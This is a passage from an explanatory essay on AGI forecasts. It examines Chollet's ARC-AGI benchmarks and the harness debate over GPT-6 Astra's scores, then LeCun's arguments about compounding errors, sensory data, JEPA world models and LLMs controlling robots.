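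No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate $I$ for a person or an LLM, and the ARC tests are a practical substitute.

### A small puzzle

Chollet published the first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with the paper. Its puzzles have the same format as the ones AlexNot attempted, with a few example pairs of coloured grids and a new grid to transform. The puzzle below is invented but similar in style. Digits represent colours, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

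| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 020 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 300 / 000 | 400 / 005 / 600 |
| Output | 000 / 000 / 020 | 000 / 000 / 300 | ? |

The intended answer is 000 / 400 / 605, because the coloured blocks fall to the floor. The first example also fits the rule "move down two rows", but the second does not. Neither example has two blocks in the same column, so the solver has to supply the idea that solid things stack.

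Chollet relies on everyone having that idea already. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes simple geometry and the understanding that objects persist and that some things act on purpose. As ARC Prize explains, a test that needed English or specialist facts would partly measure what people had been able to study. When test-takers have roughly equal prior knowledge and only a few examples to learn from, their scores should reflect how efficiently they learn. The design fails if a machine has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, because it then has much more prior knowledge than a person.

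### Why pretraining was not enough, and what o3 changed

Chollet held that larger pretraining runs could not enable LLMs to solve such puzzles. In his view, a pretrained LLM stores a vast number of patterns and responds to a prompt by retrieving or blending the closest ones. More data and a larger network add patterns, but they don't enable the model to assemble a new procedure when no stored pattern fits.

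For five years the results supported Chollet's view. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 GPT-4o, a far larger system than anything available in 2019, scored about 5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but uses to test companies' models. The run cost $20 or more per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were new to it. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

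His explanation was test-time adaptation, which means adjusting to a new problem while solving it. A reasoning model does this by writing out possible rules, checking them against the examples and discarding those that fail. Another method, test-time training, briefly retrains the network on each puzzle's examples. That method reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In a third method, the model writes and runs short programs.

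Chollet's narrow claim has held up well. According to the technical report, the newest LLMs without test-time adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But the claim mattered less for AGI dates than it seemed to, because developers added what was missing without abandoning LLMs. They added a training stage and let the model work for longer before answering.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

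ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules combine several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize tested more than 400 untrained people and kept the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The human baseline of 100% therefore means that the group together could solve every puzzle, and a typical member would score lower.

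The best entry in the 2025 contest, NVARC, used a small network with test-time training and solved 24% of the puzzles at about $0.20 each. Companies' models scored higher but cost more. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system built around Gemini 3 Pro by the company Poetiq at 54% for $30. Seven months later GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, and GPT-6.2 has since reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

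Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. With millions of these puzzles, a new one could be so similar to those the model has trained on that it hardly needs to adapt. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both early tests, whether or not developers intended it. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote that 3 was green and 6 magenta while solving puzzles given as arrays of numbers. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

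That shows the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much this raised the model's score. In Chollet's terms, the developers had increased the model's priors, so its score is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score from a person.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

In 2025, the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues tested reasoning models, including o3, on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles each built around one concept, such as "inside" or "on top of". They asked the models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the puzzles came as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did, but their stated rules relied on accidental features of the grids much more often than people's rules did.

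The falling-block puzzle shows how this can happen. A solver might conclude that the numbers in each column should increase from top to bottom. That rule fits both examples and gives the correct answer to the test, although it has nothing to do with falling. If the 4 and the 6 swapped places, the solver would answer incorrectly.

When Mitchell's team presented the puzzles as images, accuracy dropped sharply, but models often described the intended rule and then failed to apply it. A score can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of a concept. The stated rules are also imperfect evidence, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. The models tested date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the models that have since passed ARC-AGI-2. Mitchell now sits on the outside panel that reviews ARC Prize's testing policy at a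 high level.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaced the static grids of the earlier versions with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 board. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The designers tried to make practice less useful. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for a million steps to check that luck alone would not win any level after the first. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are for the competition only (*Schema*, 2026).

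The score rewards using few actions. If the median successful person needs $h$ actions on a level and the agent needs $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

as *VISTA* (2026) sets out. The level's number is its weight in the average for the game, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. Take a six-level game where the median person needs 20 actions on every level.

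| Level and weight | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 without the cap) |
| 5 | fails | 0 |
| 6 | does not reach it | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 8.77 and the weights to 21, so the agent gets 41.8% for the game. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which here is 10/21, or 47.6%.

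Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level with ten times as many actions as the median person scores only 1%. The rules were harsher at launch, when ARC Prize compared agents with the second-best person on each level and capped level scores at 1. It loosened both rules in April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score under such a tight baseline, and that the cap kept someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one from reaching 100%.

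ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that change the game as actions. An agent can take any amount of time and run any number of calculations without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how efficiently an agent uses experience, but not how efficiently it uses computing power.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best models scored under 1% at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on the semi-private games in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later. Astra reached 62.7% in early September with the same type of harness. It scored 99.9% with a different harness.

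ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. It supplies all the information needed to play, but carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress older material when the conversation gets too long. Some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are below, with the cost of each complete run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

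| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two best-known figures come from different effort settings, but the gap at any single setting is at least about as large. With the adapter, the effort setting makes little difference. This suggests most of Astra's failures under the Standard harness came from failing to retain what it had worked out, rather than from being unable to work out the rules.

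OpenAI put the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats only the rise to 62.7% as supported by the benchmark. (Chollet gave the lower figure as 66% in a post, but the published table has 62.7%.) ARC Prize now publishes both the 99.9% and 62.7% figures. It defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

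The adapter figure is better for comparing Astra with humans. Human players remember their earlier reasoning without having to write it down, and the adapter puts Astra in a more similar position. The Standard harness figure is better for comparing different companies' models, because they all get the same tools.

Others had already shown how much the harness matters. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it, although the second figure was raised by rerunning weak games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result. The ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard has a mid-July entry for another system of this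 kind, which scored 99.0% for only $400. Harness designers can study the public games, so these scores are weaker evidence than Astra's of performance on unfamiliar ones. Still, models released before Astra could evidently do much more than their official scores suggested.

### Did Astra learn as efficiently as a person?

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set its baseline. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games.

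Astra was much less economical with money. Its two headline runs cost an average of about $340 and $475 per game over 55 games. ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so Astra cost roughly twenty to forty times as much as a person. That gap could close quickly, since the cost of reaching a given ARC score has fallen steeply before.

A harder problem is that the denominator of Chollet's formula adds priors to experience, and ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience. If OpenAI trained Astra on many invented games of a similar kind, Astra began with large priors and the games were less novel to it than to a first-time human player. Nobody can rule this out from the scores. People also start with priors, since most have played games of some sort. On the semi-private games, Astra used experience at least as efficiently as people did, but whether it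 is as intelligent in Chollet's sense remains unknown.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's contests have stricter conditions than its tests of commercial models. Entries run offline on limited hardware, and winners must publish their methods. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

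In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes one of the leading entries, which used an openly available LLM, compressed to run on a single graphics card for the games. The agent tried a few actions at a time, then recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it could reopen later. It did not retrain the LLM on the test games, so everything it learned about a game was in its files and current context. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

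An agent can therefore adapt to new games without a secret model or a large data centre. The contest also gave some support to Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. A network trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This was well above GPT-4o's score on the easier first version.

Faisal also reports newer results for commercial models, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%. Whether any model has solved ARC-AGI-3 still depends on the harness.

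### The "AGI era" and Chollet's dates

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended Astra's launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about how people may later see the moment, not a report that OpenAI had measured AGI. That reading fits Brockman's reply when asked whether he was announcing AGI. He said the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). His claim can't be checked because it came with no criterion for when the AGI era begins.

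ARC Prize said it was not calling Astra AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking, and Marcus doubted that success would carry over to open-ended work. Broader measures of Astra gave conflicting results. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's combined index put Astra clearly first, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had scored eight times as high as Sol.

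When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet guessed that a leading model would saturate it in about a year, depending on how hard developers targeted it. In September he wrote that the progress Astra represents had come about twice as fast as he expected, and that the pace would surprise many people. Pixel Magazine reports that he also now expects AGI earlier than he did before.

Chollet had already shortened his AGI forecast in 2025, from about ten years to about five. In March 2026 he spoke of the early 2030s, which is nearly the same date. Astra then led him to move the date earlier. By 2025 his dates were already close to those of many forecasters he was seen as refuting, although he is often grouped with people who think AGI is far off. His technical objection was that pretraining alone would not produce AGI, and he changed his dates when developers found something to add to pretraining.

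His September statement is about one test, though. Solving a test in half the expected time doesn't show that everything else AGI requires will also take half as long as expected, especially if developers specifically targeted that test.

### Moving goalposts

Each time AI passes an ARC test, ARC Prize releases a harder one and says that AGI has not arrived. Critics call this moving the goalposts. ARC Prize replies that passing a test was never meant to show that AGI had arrived. In March 2025 it defined AGI as the point where nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its technical report on ARC-AGI-3, published in April, well before Astra, calls the remaining gap a moving target by definition.

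The scores partly support the reply. If each new test had only been a harder version of the last, models that did well on one should have done fairly well on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The games in ARC-AGI-3 evidently required something that the grids in ARC-AGI-2 did not, such as exploring and keeping track of what one has found. ARC Prize also made ARC-AGI-3 easier when it changed the scoring after launch.

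But the gaps have been closing faster.

| Test | Launch | A score above 85% | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | 15 at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, September 2026 | 5 |

The record on the ARC tests weakens any inference from "AI fails this test" to "AGI is far away", although three tests are too few for a trend line and no model has yet passed 85% on the third under the Standard harness. In March 2026, a score below 1% could have suggested that machines were decades from exploring an unfamiliar environment as people do, but six months later that conclusion would have looked badly wrong.

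The reply also makes AGI hard to establish. If AGI means that no gap can be found, no single success is enough to show it, and one more failed test is always grounds to deny it. The definition is useful for forecasting only if the people looking for gaps say how hard they have looked and treat a long search that finds none as evidence of AGI.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and is aiming at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people could solve the earlier tests without training, which gave those tests a clear human standard. Few people often have ideas that are new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that most people could not produce, a machine's failure would no longer show that it falls short of ordinary human intelligence, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder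 to answer. If the test instead requires small inventions that untrained people can manage in a few minutes, it would keep to the standard that ARC Prize set for itself in 2025.

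## Yann LeCun: compounding errors, sensory data and world models

LeCun's objection concerns the physical world, which is messier than ARC's small grids with fixed rules. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Unlike Marcus, he expects them to produce human-level AI eventually, but he doesn't think LLMs will. He left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

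LeCun argues that an LLM's errors accumulate as its answers get longer, that text contains too little information about the world, and that choosing one word after another cannot replace planning. Any of these arguments could be wrong without affecting the other two.

### Errors that accumulate

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun supposes that every token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. If these errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

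$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

An answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance of being right if $e$ = 0.01, and a 37% chance if $e$ = 0.001. To have an even chance of getting 100,000 tokens right, a model could make only about seven errors per million tokens. Any fixed error rate makes failure almost certain if the answer is long enough, which is why LeCun thought the problem needed a new design.

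LeCun has himself called independence a very strong assumption. The assumption that errors are final does more damage to the argument. A reasoning model can write a wrong line, notice that it contradicts an earlier one, and go back. Suppose that after an error the model has a probability $r$ of returning to a correct state with each new token. In the long run, moves into error and moves out of it must balance. If $p$ is the share of the time spent in a correct state, then $pe = (1-p)r$, which gives

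$$p = \frac{r}{r+e}$$

If $e$ = 0.001 and $r$ = 0.01, the model needs 100 tokens on average to recover from a mistake. The long-run share is then 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, however long the answer gets.

| Error rate $e$ | Tokens | Correct if errors are final | Correct at the end if $r$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

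Recovery helps only if the final state is what matters. It doesn't help with a list of Tower of Hanoi moves if a program rejects the whole list at the first illegal move. The value of $r$ also depends on how easily the model can detect its mistakes. A failed software test reveals a mistake immediately, while the flaws in a business plan may take a year to appear.

### Measurements on long reasoning

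Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the run got longer, and fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. For ordinary LLMs, one error made the next more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. Reasoning models largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply.

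Software around the model can also suppress errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had an LLM solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The software requested one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led by three votes. If a model picks the right move 99.8% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a vote goes wrong is about $(0.002/0.998)^3$, or eight in a billion, and the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99%. Without voting, it is practically zero. However, the prompt explained how to solve the puzzle, and few jobs split so neatly into small steps that require no memory of the others.

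On more realistic tasks, LeCun's formula fits better. Toby Ord found that METR's results up to early 2025 roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in $(1-e)^n$. But the risk differs between models. The record time horizon rose from about five hours in January 2026 to forty in November, so if Ord's pattern still holds, the risk per minute fell to an eighth of what it had been. The formula may describe how a given system fails on long tasks, but it doesn't limit what later systems can do.

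### The bytes a child sees

LeCun's data argument compares the text an LLM learns from with what a young child sees. His latest version comes from an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion would cover almost all publicly available text. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes (TB), which LeCun rounds up to 100.

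A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at 2 megabytes (MB) per second. The total is

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. In early 2024, his calculation favoured the child much more heavily because he assumed less text and ten times as much visual data.

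| | Early 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes: 20 TB | 20–30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes: 60–90 TB |
| Flow through the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Seen by age four | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Child's data divided by text | 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The two amounts are nearly equal on current figures, so the comparison gives little reason to think that LLMs have too little data. LeCun's case now depends on the kind of information the data contains.

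The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. A minute of speech takes up about 10 MB on a compact disc, over ten thousand times as much as its transcript, which is under a kilobyte. The recording captures the speaker's voice and mood, but it doesn't contain ten thousand times as much knowledge. Video also contains a lot of repetition, because each frame is almost the same as the one before. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, since a system can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. That is a fair answer, but in giving it he concedes that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

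People born blind provide a test of LeCun's argument, because they develop ordinary intelligence without visual data. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so LeCun's figure works out at one byte per fibre per second. The two hearing nerves have about 30,000 fibres each, and Corniani and Saal estimate in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (2020) that touch has about 230,000. At the same rate per fibre, hearing and touch would give a blind child about 17 TB by age four, less than a third of the text in LeCun's comparison. People born blind even learn a good deal about the visual world through language. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults reasoned in much the same way about the colours of unfamiliar objects.

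Vision is therefore not essential, and neither is a hundred terabytes of sensory data. But blind children still handle things, move around, and feel and hear the results of their actions. Their development leaves open the possibility that a mind needs some physical experience that no amount of reading could replace.

The conclusion about "text alone" also applies to fewer systems now, because leading general-purpose models take in images as well as text, and developers can add video. LeCun's disagreement with their developers is increasingly about what a model should learn to predict from such data.

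### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. A neural network would learn this model from video and other sensory data and represent it as numbers, rather than as the explicit rules and labels in the symbolic models that Marcus favours. LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

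Someone watching a video of a cup sliding off a table in front of a tree can predict that the cup will fall, but not how every leaf will move. A network that must predict each pixel is penalised for every misplaced leaf, so it may learn to output a blurred average or use much of its capacity on the leaves. A JEPA instead predicts a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the scene and can omit the leaves.

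Training hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part $x$ into a representation $s_x$, and a second encoder turns the hidden part $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor then tries to work out $s_y$ from $s_x$. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error

$$L = \lVert P(s_x) - s_y \rVert$$

An obvious way to cheat is for both encoders to output the same numbers for every video. The error is then zero, although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One common remedy is to leave the second encoder out of the direct training and make its settings $\bar\theta$ a slow average of the first encoder's settings $\theta$:

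$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$$

with $m$ close to 1. This works well in practice, although it doesn't rule out collapse in principle. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, add a penalty that pushes the representations of different inputs to spread out evenly in all directions, like a round cloud. If every input had the same representation, the penalty would be large.

To plan, the system also has to learn what actions do. It encodes an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, then considers many possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, the predictor computes the representation that should result, and the system measures how far that representation is from the goal's. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the comparison several times. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image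 and plans again.

LLMs can do something similar in words, by proposing a course of action, reasoning about its consequences and rejecting it. LeCun objects that words are a poor way to predict how a wet plate will slide. His objection seems right for physical movement, but much less so for planning a computer program or a proof.

### Whether language models already contain world models

LeCun's argument would be weaker if predicting tokens could itself produce a world model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers never gave the network a board position, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match.

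But such models can be badly flawed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its routes were almost always valid, but the street map implied by its answers included impossible roads and flyovers. When the researchers introduced detours, its performance dropped sharply. The two experiments suggest that predicting sequences can produce a partial world model, and that good predictions on familiar cases don't show how accurate that model is. Both used small networks trained for one task, so they don't settle what the largest LLMs have learned.

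### V-JEPA 2

The best-known test of LeCun's approach on robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta. They trained a network with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then used less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to train a predictor that takes actions into account. They ran the system on arms in two laboratories, neither of which had supplied any training data.

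The table gives the average success rates, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. For comparison, the team tested Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

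This was a strong result for a system trained on so little robot data, and it supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn something useful for acting by watching video. But the tasks were simple, and the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate goals for the pick-and-place tasks. The system also needed about 16 seconds of computing per action, and its performance depended on the camera's position.

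AMI Labs has disclosed little since. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has used partnerships to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

In a study published online on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero argue that a small model with the right data can form a better representation of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This supports the idea that the choice of training data and method can matter more than size. It doesn't show that the small model can do more, since a model must also be able to use its representation to act usefully.

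NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes another project, which LeCun developed with Wang and two other colleagues at New York University. The world model can adjust while it is planning if, for example, an object weighs less than expected. A robot in a home would need this ability, because no training set could include every home.

### General models that control robots

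Meanwhile, developers of LLMs have made their own progress with robots. In 2022, Google's SayCan used an LLM to break a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and left the movements to other software. A year later, Google took an LLM that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, directly output the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that RT-2's largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, which was too slow for many tasks.

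Researchers call such systems vision-language-action models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's most capable one so far. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports large gains over an earlier model. Success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

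A humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets from bins and put them in the right containers with 96% success. One Gemini model tracked the overall job and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. This is far beyond V-JEPA 2's tests with a cup and a box, although the tests are too different to compare directly. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A factory might also find one failure in 25 unacceptable.

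LLMs that have no separate robot version can now control robots, which is more surprising given LeCun's argument. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

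GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model reached its destination in every walking test. On the remaining tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts.

Across all nine models and 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry got into the washing machine. Pressing a piano key requires a hand to reach a known position, but a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it and is hard to describe in words or code. LeCun would expect an LLM to fail at this sort of task.

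Results with real robots are similarly mixed. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many tests into one index. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), it ranks two LLMs, Astra and Fable 5.2, above every dedicated robot model. But on the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best LLM fully completes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

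Playground calculates that this could rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, or to about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher figure is extrapolated from less than three months of data. Robotics forecasts also have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

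Playground found that Astra and Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding scores predict, and it believes developers have trained them specifically for robots. If so, text and code were not enough, as LeCun says. But developers filled part of the gap by training the same kind of model further, without adopting his design.

### Understanding a scene and acting in it

Bhamidipaty and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence of a gap between how models handle language and how they handle the physical world. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first by describing the situations in writing and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.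 The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the figures don't predict how often accidents would happen in a home.

RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, showed a similar divide. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading LLMs beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a dedicated model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one case an LLM recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly. It could evidently make the movement but had not worked out from the image how to hold a pot.

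Describing the scene in words can also limit a robot's performance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking out the right object. When it had to choose from ready-made movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the test. This fits LeCun's view that text leaves out much of what a robot needs, but the system that did well with images was also an LLM.

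Speed is another obstacle. Astra pauses for seconds at a time before it moves, and it is too large to run on the robot. Roboticists whom Williams interviewed disagreed about the consequences. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model might handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes, and that robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed. V-JEPA 2 was also slow, so speed is not a reason to prefer LeCun's approach to LLMs.

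How much these objections affect AGI forecasts depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must automate most paid work, including physical jobs, a machine that can't load a dishwasher is far from qualifying. If AGI means matching people on most cognitive tasks, poor physical skills don't count against it, and LeCun must show that weak physical understanding also limits thinking. He accepts that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics. Those are among the main skills AI research requires, so LLMs might help develop the world models they lack.

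### Teenagers and self-driving cars

LeCun often illustrates the gap with driving. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his explanation that text is fairly predictable, whereas most real-world information is not.

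A few hours is an underestimate, since many American states require about fifty hours of supervised practice. More importantly, a 17-year-old has already spent nearly 100,000 waking hours watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. LeCun would agree, because he thinks people acquire their world model in those years. But that means he is comparing the last stage of a person's learning with all of a machine's. It would be fairer to ask how much practice a machine needs after broad earlier training. Artificial Analysis' humanoid test partly answers this. After five attempts, the best model could do some tasks perfectly and others not at all.

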